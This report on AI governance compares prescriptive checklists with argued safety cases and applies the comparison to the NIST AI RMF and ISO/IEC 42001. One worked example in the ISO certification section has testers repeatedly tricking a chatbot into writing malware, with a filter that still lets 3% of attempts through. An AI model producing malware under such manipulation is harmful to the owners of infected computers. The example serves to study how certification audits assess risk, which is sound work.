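# Prescribed Steps and Argued Safety in AI Governance: NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU Code of Practice and California's Frontier AI Law

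## Process checklists and argued safety cases

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company policies that control how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns what companies that build AI systems must do before releasing them. A rule can require specific steps and records, such as running a test, keeping a log or appointing an officer. An inspector can check such a *prescriptive element* without judging whether the system is safe. A rule can also contain an *argued element*, which requires the developer to justify, with evidence, its conclusion that a risk is acceptable. Most instruments combine the two, and how much an outsider can learn from the paperwork depends on the mix.

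Four instruments matter most here. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI, in December 2023, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. The EU Code here means the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts wrote. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is binding law and took effect in January 2026.

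Both kinds of rule are older than AI, and two military standards are fairly pure examples of them. The American one is a *process checklist*, a document that mainly prescribes how an organisation manages risk. The British one calls for a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

### The American checklist

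The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out eight steps. The contractor and the government's programme manager write down their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, list possible ways to reduce it, carry out the ones they choose, verify that these work, obtain formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and keep managing it while the system is in service. In 2024 a presentation to the NDIA, a US defence industry association, reported 62 gaps in the standard and a possible successor. The 2012 standard remains in use, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement, refers to it.

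A database called the hazard tracking system holds the hazard list. Each entry records the hazard, the accident it could cause, the risk ratings, the measures considered and chosen, the proof that they reduced the risk, and the acceptance decision. The engineer rates each hazard's severity as Catastrophic, Critical, Marginal or Negligible. Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Negligible covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000. The engineer then picks a probability level from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable). Level F is reserved for hazards that the designers have removed altogether, so training, warnings or protective clothing cannot bring a hazard down to F. A matrix converts each pair of severity and probability into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium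 or Low.

The US Department of Defense requires an official with the right authority to accept the risk before a system exposes anyone to a known hazard. A separate departmental instruction determines which official, and for Serious and High risks a representative of the users must formally agree first. The department defines acceptable risk as whatever that authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so the definition sets no numerical limit and requires no reason. An inspector can easily check that the risk was accepted by looking for the official's signature.

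### The British safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which proposes safety cases for the most capable AI systems, traces the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in these industries used to show safety by following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether this made them examine their own systems thoroughly. British defence procurement made the same change in January 2005. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* explains that Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56 moved away from mandating specific processes and asked suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments.

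The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (00-056, current issue 2023) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and show that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Its author therefore has to specify how and where the system will be used, because nobody can write a safety case for a machine in general.

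A safety case has a few standard parts. The *claim* is what the author wants the reader to accept, and it is usually divided into smaller claims. *Evidence* includes test results, service records and analyses. The *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. *Assumptions* are what the author takes to be true without showing it. A *defeater* is a possible fact or event that would overturn the argument's conclusion. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a near equivalent, "counter-evidence", for evidence that could refute a safety claim, and requires contractors to use engineering methods that can detect it. Authors often draw a safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the Ministry's online guidance, explains how to do this, including how to record an assumption that one system makes about another.

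A safety case puts the burden of proof on its author. Buhl and colleagues describe the system as presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

### A relief valve, both ways

A compressor fills a compressed-air tank in a workshop, and a pressure switch stops the compressor at 8 bar. If the switch sticks, the pressure climbs until a relief valve opens at 10 bar and lets air out. If the valve sticks too, the tank bursts and may kill anyone standing nearby. With a switch that sticks once in 20 years and a valve that fails to open one time in 100 when needed, the tank bursts 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. All figures for the tank are illustrative.

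An engineer working to MIL-STD-882E enters "overpressure" in the hazard list and rates its severity Catastrophic, because a burst could kill someone. The engineer can rate its probability using the example bands in the standard's appendix.

| Arrangement | Frequency of a burst | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch only | 0.05 a year | Probable | High |
| Switch and relief valve | 0.0005 a year | Remote | Serious |
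| Switch, relief valve and a second cut-out | 0.000005 a year | Remote | Serious |
| Switch and relief valve, counted over a ten-year life | 0.005 per lifetime | Occasional | High |

Fitting the valve lowers the risk from High to Serious. To complete the entry, the engineer tests the valve, records the result, gets the user representative's agreement and sends the entry to the official who can accept a Serious risk.

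It is also less informative than it looks. The Remote band runs from one in a million to one in 1,000, so a second cut-out that makes a burst a hundred times rarer leaves the rating unchanged. The rating also depends on the unit. The US Department of Defense lets a programme count accidents per year of service, per flight hour or per lifetime of an item, and counting over ten years turns a Serious risk into a High one even though the tank is the same. The programme has to write down its numerical definitions, but the eight steps do not require it to defend them, or to explain in the finished entry why the valve test justifies a figure of one in 100. A careful engineer would add that explanation, but it is possible to fill in every field without it.

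The author of a safety case begins with an *acceptance criterion*, the stated test that decides whether a risk is low enough to go ahead. Let the criterion be that the tank may burst no more than 0.001 times a year. The main claim is that this tank meets it, in this workshop, with this compressor and with a yearly check of the valve. Four smaller claims hold the main one up:

- The switch sticks no more than 0.05 times a year. Evidence: the service records of 40 identical switches over ten years, with 20 failures.
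- The valve fails to open no more than once in 100 demands. Evidence: 300 bench tests without a failure.
- An open valve releases air faster than the compressor can supply it. Evidence: measured flows of 1,200 and 800 litres a minute.
- The switch and the valve do not fail for the same reason. This is an assumption, with no evidence behind it yet.

The claim about the valve relies on reasoning as well as a test result. If valves of this type failed one time in 100, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than one in 100. A hundred tests without a failure would not have been enough, because they rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, which exceeds the limit. A checklist would record "valve tested, no failures" after either 100 or 300 tests. With 300 tests, and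 taking the switch's rate as known, the estimate is 0.0005, half the limit. The gap between the measured risk and the acceptance limit is the *safety margin*, which allows for error and change.

ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry's guidance for its own project teams, ranks these arguments by strength. Deductive arguments, whose conclusions are already implicit in the evidence, come first. The comparison of air flows is deductive. Inductive arguments come second because they go beyond the evidence, as the step from 300 tests to all future demands does. Arguments from expert judgement or custom come last, and a fitter's assurance that "these valves never stick" would be an argument of this last kind.

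British practice also requires more than meeting a limit. The UK Ministry of Defence has to reduce risks to life to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing each risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. Over ten years the second cut-out would prevent 0.00495 bursts. If a burst kills one person and the owner values a prevented death at £2 million, the cut-out is worth £9,900. A £500 cut-out costs far less than that, so the owner must fit it or explain why not. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers must also reduce risks as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, but the second cut-out made no difference in the matrix.

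The argument looks better than the checklist so far, but its weak point is the fourth claim. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.01 is valid only if the valve is no more likely to stick when the switch has stuck. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DEF STAN 00-056 Part 02*, the guidance volume of the standard, calls for evidence of this kind of independence when safety depends on several elements. Suppose the workshop is damp and both devices rust. If the valve is stuck one in every ten times the switch sticks, the tank bursts 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 times a year, five times the limit. The damp is therefore a defeater, and it also undermines the case for the second cut-out, which would rust in the same air.

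The argument can fail in other ways. The 300 tests may have used new valves, while the one on the tank is six years old. If somebody replaces the compressor with a model that delivers 1,500 litres a minute, even the deductive step fails. Worse, rust may thin the wall until the tank bursts at 7 bar, a pressure too low to trigger the switch or the valve. Because the argument doesn't cover the wall, its calculations would still be correct, and a reader who checked them would be reassured. A prescriptive rule, "measure the wall thickness every year", would have caught the problem.

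Critics make this complaint about safety cases in general. Buhl and colleagues report the critics' view that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. The same paper finds little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. The tank example suggests that an explicit argument gives reviewers something to challenge, and that its value depends a good deal on whether they challenge it.

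### A range, and seven questions to place an instrument on it

The two standards are at opposite ends of a range, but each contains elements of the other. MIL-STD-882E includes an optional Task 301, in which the contractor writes a safety assessment report. The report gathers the risk matrix, the test results and the remaining risks, and ends with something close to a safety case's claim, a statement on whether the system is ready to test, operate or move to the next phase. When the UK Ministry of Defence compared the two standards, it called MIL-STD-882E "process-based" and concluded that following it should produce much of the evidence for a safety case but not the case itself. To use the American standard on a British project, a contractor has to carry out Task 301 and then add a structured argument to the report.

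Defence Standard 00-56 prescribes much of the contractor's work. The contractor must keep a hazard log, run safety audits, trace every safety requirement to its source and prefer measures in a fixed order, from eliminating the hazard down through protective clothing to monitoring. The 2023 issue changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall". For broadly acceptable risks, a contractor can make the safety argument simply by citing up-to-date codes and established good practice. The argument matters most where the prescribed steps cannot be completed. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of machine learning. Engineers may be unable to trace a safety requirement into software that has learned its behaviour from data, and must then supply an alternative argument.

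Almost every instrument is a mixture, so a label such as "process-based" is not very informative. Seven narrower questions are more useful, and the two military standards show how much the answers can differ.

1. Who sets the acceptable level of risk, and is it stated? Under MIL-STD-882E, officials decide case by case, and no level in the matrix counts as acceptable in itself. Under Defence Standard 00-56, the contractor evaluates risks against criteria agreed in the project's safety management plan, within a legal duty to make risks tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

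2. Must the document assert that the risk is acceptable? In the American system the official's acceptance does this job, and a hazard entry can be complete without any such statement by the contractor. A British safety case exists to support the assertion. It can also end in the opposite one: ASEMS treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion.

3. Must it give reasons linking the evidence to that assertion? This is the dividing line between the two standards. The tank's hazard entry needed a test result, while its safety case needed an account of why 300 tests were enough and 100 were not.

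4. Is the evidence fixed by rule or chosen by the developer? Both standards leave room for choice. The American one offers a menu of analysis tasks from which the contract selects. The British one lets the contractor choose the methods, then requires a justification of them and a diversity of evidence, so that one faulty test cannot bring down the whole argument.

5. Must it name the conditions under which the conclusion would fail? The UK Ministry of Defence requires safety case reports to state assumptions and limitations on safe use. For the tank these would include the size of the compressor and, with luck, the damp. Under MIL-STD-882E, officials must accept a risk afresh when later data show that it has changed, but the eight steps do not make anyone list in advance what such data would look like.

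6. Does anyone independent test the reasoning? Many outside checks are *procedural audits*, which confirm that an organisation followed the required processes and do not judge whether the product is safe. The British independent safety auditor has a wider job, which includes deciding whether the safety work is "correct, valid and fit for purpose". ASEMS goes further and says that people should challenge the arguments "in an attempt to refute them" throughout the system's life.

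7. Can anyone stop a release if the reasoning fails? Here the two standards are closer than their methods would suggest. An American official can refuse to accept the risk, and the system then cannot lawfully go into use with that hazard open. In Britain the Defence Safety Authority, the Ministry's internal regulator, can withdraw the approvals needed to operate equipment. A checklist with a veto behind it may well protect people better than a fine argument that nobody has the power to reject.

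## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST released it on January 26, 2023. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. The framework is for anyone who designs, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. The framework document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The matrix in MIL-STD-882E uses the same two factors.

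### Outcomes, suggestions and profiles

The core of the framework is a list of 72 short statements, which NIST calls subcategories, grouped into 19 categories under four functions. Govern (19 subcategories) covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map (18) covers what an AI system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong. Measure (22) covers testing and monitoring, and Manage (13) covers the decisions that follow.

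Each subcategory describes an outcome that the organisation should reach. Under GOVERN 1.6, for example, the organisation has a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems, such as a database or spreadsheet. The Playbook, an online companion, suggests actions for reaching these outcomes and questions to answer in writing. Users can follow as much or as little of it as they like. NIST also publishes *profiles*, which adapt the framework to a particular use. Its generative AI profile, published in July 2024, proposes actions for the risks specific to that technology.

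NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may choose which categories to apply and, once governance is in place, can perform the functions in any order. The framework is still close to a process checklist in the sense of the previous section, because an inspector could confirm most of the outcomes by finding a policy, a named person or a file. About half of the subcategories explicitly call for documentation.

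### One risk through the four functions

A hospital wants to use an AI system that reads patients' messages and moves urgent ones to the front of a nurse's queue. The risk is that the system misses a message from someone having a heart attack. The table applies the framework to this risk, using invented figures.

| Function | What the hospital does | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Makes the medical director responsible for the decision, adds the system to the inventory and looks up the relevant laws | Policy, list of roles, inventory entry |
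| Map | Describes the patients and the setting, decides to tolerate at most 2% of urgent messages missed, and estimates how often a miss would injure someone | Description of use, written tolerance, estimate of likelihood and harm |
| Measure | Tries the system on 400 old messages that doctors had marked urgent, and finds that it misses four, or 1% | Test set, method, results, known limits |
| Manage | Decides to go ahead, has a nurse read all other messages within four hours, and arranges monthly checks and a way to switch the system off | Response plan, list of remaining risks, monitoring plan |

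A new manager could learn from the file who approved the system, what they tested and what to watch for. The hospital also gets two chances to stop, because NIST expects an initial go/no-go decision after Map and another in Manage.

The weak point is the inference from the test result to the claim that the miss rate is within tolerance. Four misses in 400 messages and eight in 800 are both 1%, but only the second result justifies 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. As with the relief valve, the record has the same fields either way. A careful user would probably notice the problem, since one of the Playbook's questions for NIST's Measure function is how accurate and useful the metrics are, but users can leave that question out.

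### Where the framework comes close to a safety case

Three subcategories contain argued elements, or something near them.

- MAP 1.5: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."
- MEASURE 2.6: The system to be deployed "is demonstrated to be safe" and "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". It must also be able to fail safely.
- MANAGE 1.1, in the wording of NIST (2023): "A determination is made" on whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed".

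MAP 1.5 supplies an acceptance criterion, MEASURE 2.6 a claim that the system meets it, and MANAGE 1.1 a decision on whether to proceed. Together they form the basic outline of a safety case. In MEASURE 2.6, NIST asks that the system be "demonstrated" to be safe, whereas for security and fairness it asks only that organisations evaluate the system and document the results.

However, the organisation that wants to use the system sets the acceptance criterion. NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the right level depends on the use and on the organisation's circumstances. Existing laws and industry rules come first, and where there are none, organisations should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. This makes sense for a document that has to serve both a hospital and the maker of a spam filter. It also means that a hospital with a disappointing test result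 could satisfy MEASURE 2.6 by raising its tolerance from 2% to 5%, without changing the system. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on that function, suggests reviewing tolerances regularly and adjusting them based on monitoring. It also suggests documenting how the organisation set them, which would at least leave a record of such a change.

NIST comes closest to setting a risk limit in its passage on unacceptable risks, which says that organisations should stop development and deployment if severe harm is occurring or "catastrophic risks are present". They can resume once they can manage the risks sufficiently, but each organisation judges for itself whether it can do so. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. The most capable AI models could well be such a case, since there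 is no agreed figure for, say, a tolerable chance of helping someone build a biological weapon.

The second shortfall is that NIST asks for a demonstration without asking for an argument. MEASURE 2.6 is worded in the passive, so it doesn't specify who must give the demonstration or who must be convinced. Neither MEASURE 2.6 nor MANAGE 1.1 calls for a written result, although ten of the 13 subcategories in MEASURE 2.6's category mention documentation. The Playbook helps a little. It describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice, and it suggests recording how well the system performs and what trade-offs it involves. But its documentation questions for MANAGE 1.1 cover the system's goals, specifications and metrics, not why the remaining risk is acceptable.

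Finally, NIST's framework does not require anyone to read the resulting documents. A British contractor writes a safety case for people who can reject it, while a user of the framework can file the documents without showing them to anyone. Some of the information may still reach others, because MANAGE 1.4 asks organisations to document the remaining risks to buyers and end users, and the Playbook suggests procedures for disclosing them. The hospital might thus receive a list of known risks from the company that sold it the system, but not necessarily the company's reasons for thinking them acceptable.

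### The revision

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current. NIST states on the framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that it is revising the text, but gives no date or version number for the revision. Under NIST's numbering, a minor revision would be 1.1 and a major one 2.0. NIST appears to have published no draft of either. Separately, it has promised to review the framework by 2028, with formal input from the AI community.

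The revision began in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies that use the framework, predicts that the four functions will survive. The most obvious target is the category GOVERN 3, which concerns workforce diversity. The three subcategories that come close to a safety case don't cover any of the listed subjects, so they may well stay unchanged.

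NIST has started on a new profile for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. On April 7, 2026 it released a two-page outline, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), and invited operators and suppliers to contribute. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system. Some of the outline's examples are more demanding than the framework. In one, the operators of a plant-monitoring system watch for changes that take it outside "verified regions of validity", meaning the conditions in which somebody has checked that it works. If the finished profile includes that idea, operators would have to know under what conditions their evidence stops applying, which the general framework leaves vaguer.

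Because of an executive order of September 29, 2026, NIST is replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated the day after the order, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

### How a voluntary text gains legal weight

A legislature can give voluntary guidance legal force by referring to it. Colorado did this in two ways in SB 24-205, its AI act of 2024. Companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, would have had to run a risk management programme, and NIST's framework was one of the standards for judging whether that programme was reasonable. A company that found and fixed its own violation could also have defended itself in court by showing that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework such as NIST's. The act referred to the latest version,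 so NIST could have changed what the defence required without a vote in Colorado. Because users may choose which parts of NIST's framework to apply, a court would also have had to decide what counts as complying with it.

No court ever had to apply the act, because Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law, SB 26-189. Companies must comply with the new law from January 1, 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, describes the law's main duties. Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Those companies must notify people before using AI for an important decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer to correct wrong data and provide a human review. These duties are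 prescriptive, and the report does not list following NIST's framework among them.

Enforcement may be lenient at first. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies have only the attorney general's word that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended altogether because of the AI company xAI's lawsuit against the old act. Crenshaw and Zweifel-Keegan, both writing later, treat the January date as still applying.

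Texas has kept a defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 for companies that discover a violation through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. California takes a lighter approach, requiring large developers to describe how they use national and international standards.

A law that rewards companies for using the framework makes most sense if using it reduces harm. NIST has offered only expectations of this, not measurements, and its overview page describes the framework's section on effectiveness as an account of "expected benefits". NIST also cautions that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability and incentives that risk management needs. The effect would be hard to measure because users don't have to report that they use the framework, and two companies that both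 claim to follow it may have chosen quite different subcategories.

### Answers to the seven questions

1. Who sets the acceptable level of risk, and is it stated? The organisation sets it, within whatever limits the law imposes, and MAP 1.5 asks for it in writing. On this point NIST goes further than MIL-STD-882E, under which an official can accept each risk without stating a general level.

2. Must the document assert that the risk is acceptable? No. An organisation that achieves MEASURE 2.6 has in effect made that assertion, but it doesn't have to write it down, and it may leave the subcategory out.

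3. Must it give reasons linking the evidence to that assertion? No. The closest NIST comes is its advice on trade-offs, such as accuracy against privacy, which organisations should resolve in a way that is transparent and "appropriately justifiable".

4. Is the evidence fixed by rule or chosen by the developer? The developer chooses it. NIST recommends human judgement in selecting both the metrics and their threshold values. It does ask organisations to document the risks that they cannot or will not measure, and to evaluate whether their metrics work.

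5. Must it name the conditions under which the conclusion would fail? Partly. MAP 1.1 covers assumptions about the system and its uses, and MEASURE 2.5 covers the limits of applying test results to new conditions. If all 400 test messages were in English, the hospital should record that. It doesn't have to work out which facts would overturn its decision.

6. Does anyone independent test the reasoning? Only if the organisation wants it. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a colleague from another department is enough.

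7. Can anyone stop a release if the reasoning fails? The organisation's own managers can, and MANAGE 2.4 asks them to assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NIST cannot. A regulator could step in only under some other law.

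## Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

A company can follow the NIST framework without showing its paperwork to anyone outside, but to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 it has to show that paperwork to an outside auditor, who comes back every year. The auditor examines the company's *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records through which it runs part of its work. The certificate therefore covers how the company manages AI, not the AI systems it builds. ISO 9001, ISO's best-known management system standard, works the same way for quality, so a bakery's ISO 9001 certificate covers how it controls its baking but not the bread it sells. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifiers, bars certified companies from putting the certification mark on a product.

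### What the organisation must do

Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a vendor's summary, points out that the requirements run from clause 4 to clause 10, in the same order as in ISO's other management standards. The organisation first sets the *scope*, which is the set of activities and AI systems that the management system covers. It may leave some out, so a certificate means little to a reader who hasn't seen the scope. Its top managers then adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide staff and money.

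Clause 6 of ISO (2023) contains most of the work on risk, divided into risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. For the risk assessment, the organisation writes criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It identifies its risks, estimates how likely each is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and society, and compares the result with the criteria. The method has to give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The impact assessment covers only what the AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. The organisation must take the findings of the impact assessment into account in the risk assessment.

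Risk treatment means choosing *controls*, the standard's word for measures that change a risk. An authorized manager must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risks, much as an American official does under MIL-STD-882E.

The last requirements keep the management system running. The organisation must audit itself at planned intervals, using people who can be impartial about the work they examine, and top managers must review the results. When the organisation finds a failure, it has to correct it, look for the cause, check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere and confirm that the fix worked. Much of this overlaps with the NIST framework, and NIST has published a table that matches its subcategories to ISO's clauses.

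### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*. They cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for outsiders, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most are general. For example, one requires the organisation to define and document how it tests an AI system but doesn't specify the tests or a pass mark.

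An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It compares the controls it has chosen with the annex to check that it hasn't missed any it needs, and adds others where the annex doesn't cover its needs. It records the outcome in a *Statement of Applicability*, which a guide by ISO 42001 Consultant describes as a register of every Annex A control, showing whether it applies, why or why not, and how far the organisation has implemented it.

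Suppose a company develops a chatbot and worries that users will trick it into writing malware. Part of its statement might look like this.

| Control | Applies? | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (A.6.2.4) | Yes | Users may trick the chatbot into writing malware, and testers need to find out how often |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Yes | Security staff need the logs to detect and investigate attacks |
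| Processes for responsible use of AI (A.9.2) | No | The company develops a chatbot but uses no AI in its own work |

The column of justifications is the main part of the standard that relies on argument, and it gives an auditor something to dispute. For example, the third entry would fail if the auditor saw a programmer using an AI coding assistant. The company would then have to include the control or find a better reason for leaving it out.

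But the company has to justify only its choice of controls, not the risk that remains once they are in place. It explains why it tests the chatbot, but doesn't have to explain why the results are good enough. A Statement of Applicability for the compressed-air tank in the first section would likewise give a reason for fitting the relief valve without giving one for trusting the valve's test results.

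### The audit, step by step

1. *Document review.* The auditor reads the scope, the policy, the risk assessment and the results of the internal audit, and decides whether the company is ready to go on. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Controls List* places the Statement of Applicability among the first documents the auditor reads.

2. *Site audit.* The auditor interviews staff and samples records to find out whether people do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick three of the chatbot's last ten updates and ask for the test report on each.

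3. *Nonconformities.* The auditor writes up each failure to meet a requirement. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the company has to fix it before it can get a certificate. For a minor one, such as a single missing report, an acceptable plan for correcting it is enough.

4. *Certificate.* Somebody at the certification company who took no part in the audit makes the decision. The certificate lasts three years.

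5. *Surveillance visits.* The auditor returns at least once a year to check a part of the system, and conducts a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs these steps for management systems of every kind, from food safety to information security. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which contains extra requirements for companies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI, the British standards body, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. EVS, its Estonian counterpart, in *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), names ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses special challenges. An auditor who knows how developers test chatbots is less likely to be misled by a thin test report,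 but the task is still to audit the management system.

### How a risky chatbot passes

The chatbot company's testers try 1,000 times to get the chatbot to produce malware and succeed 150 times. The company scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, each rated from 1 to 5, and under its written criteria, any score up to 12 is acceptable. A success rate above 10% counts as a likelihood of 5. This risk has a severity of 4, so it scores 20 and the company has to act.

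The company adds a filter, which stops 120 of the 150 successful attempts. The other 30 are 3% of all attempts, which is likelihood 3 on its scale, so the score falls to 12. The chief technology officer approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk, and the company releases the chatbot. If people then make 100,000 such attempts a year and succeed as often as the testers did, they will obtain malware about 3,000 times.

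Many people would call that a high risk, but the auditor need not object. The auditor finds written criteria, an assessment that follows them, a filter that works as described, a complete Statement of Applicability and the right signature. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit that 3,000 pieces of malware would exceed. A rival whose chatbot fails only three times in 1,000 could receive a nonconformity if no manager had signed off on the remaining risk.

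A good auditor may well raise two questions. The assessment method must produce valid results, so the auditor could fairly ask whether a scale that ignores the number of attempts does so. If the company's AI policy promises that its products will not help criminals, the auditor could also ask how 3% fits with that promise. But the company could answer both questions by changing its paperwork, with a vaguer policy and a new scale with a higher limit, and leave the chatbot as it is.

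### What a certificate is worth

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one frontier developer with a certificate. In January 2025 it announced accredited certification of "our AI management system", meaning that an accreditation body had vetted the certifier (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic describes the certification as "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. This fairly describes what such an audit can establish, but the claim is about the framework and not the safety of any Claude model. The announcement came six months before ISO and IEC published the special rules for certifiers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry body's public register, has shown the company under ISO/IEC 42001 since October 2025.

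Certification has advantages over a voluntary framework that nobody checks. Users of NIST's framework can choose which parts to follow, but every certified company has met clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001. Customers can therefore compare how certified companies organise the work, but not their level of risk, since each company sets its own scope and criteria.

The auditor's yearly visits also give a company a reason to keep its safeguards running after release. If it switches off a malware filter because customers complain that it is slow, the auditor may ask to see the filter working. Outsiders also notice things that colleagues overlook or prefer not to mention. However, the company pays the certifier and can choose a different one next time, which gives the certifier an incentive to be lenient. ISO/IEC 17021-1 limits this problem by forbidding certifiers to act as consultants on the systems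 they certify. Yearly visits are also infrequent for a developer that releases several models a year, some of which may be released and withdrawn before the auditor returns.

### Why Europe wrote its own standard

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to run a quality management system. A provider can show compliance by following a *harmonised standard*, a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the duties the standard covers.

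ISO/IEC 42001 looked like a natural candidate, but the Commission's experts doubted that it would do. In May 2023, before ISO and IEC had published it, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, found that the international standards then under consideration covered the Act's requirements only partially. A year later, the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of webinar slides, listed four problems with ISO/IEC 42001 and a companion document on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894:

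- They define risk differently. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In ISO's management standards it is the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad.
- They concentrate on the organisation and have little to say about the product.
- They contain much guidance and few requirements.
- They leave technical gaps in their coverage of the Act.

The complaint about guidance applies better to ISO/IEC 23894, which consists of guidance, than to ISO/IEC 42001, which contains requirements. The first two complaints are more serious. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by Commission researchers giving their own views, explains that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For the chatbot company, 3,000 pieces of malware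 are partly a threat to its reputation, but the owners of the infected computers suffer the harm directly. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an impact assessment that covers such people, and the brief accepts that a European standard could borrow some of its clauses.

The same brief from the Commission's researchers asks for standards that are "sufficiently prescriptive", with clear criteria that a provider can follow and an assessor can check. It also asks providers to demonstrate through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their measures against risk work, but it does not ask for a full safety case.

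The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote the replacement, *prEN 18286*, and sent a draft out for comment in October 2025. The draft explains that quality "can be understood as compliance" with the Act's requirements for providers. It answers the Commission's complaint directly by having separate clauses for risks to the functioning of the management system and risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Other clauses cover design, testing, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex shows how the draft corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, which should help companies that already hold a certificate. The draft is still a management standard, and *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes its contents as controls that organisations can "implement and audit".

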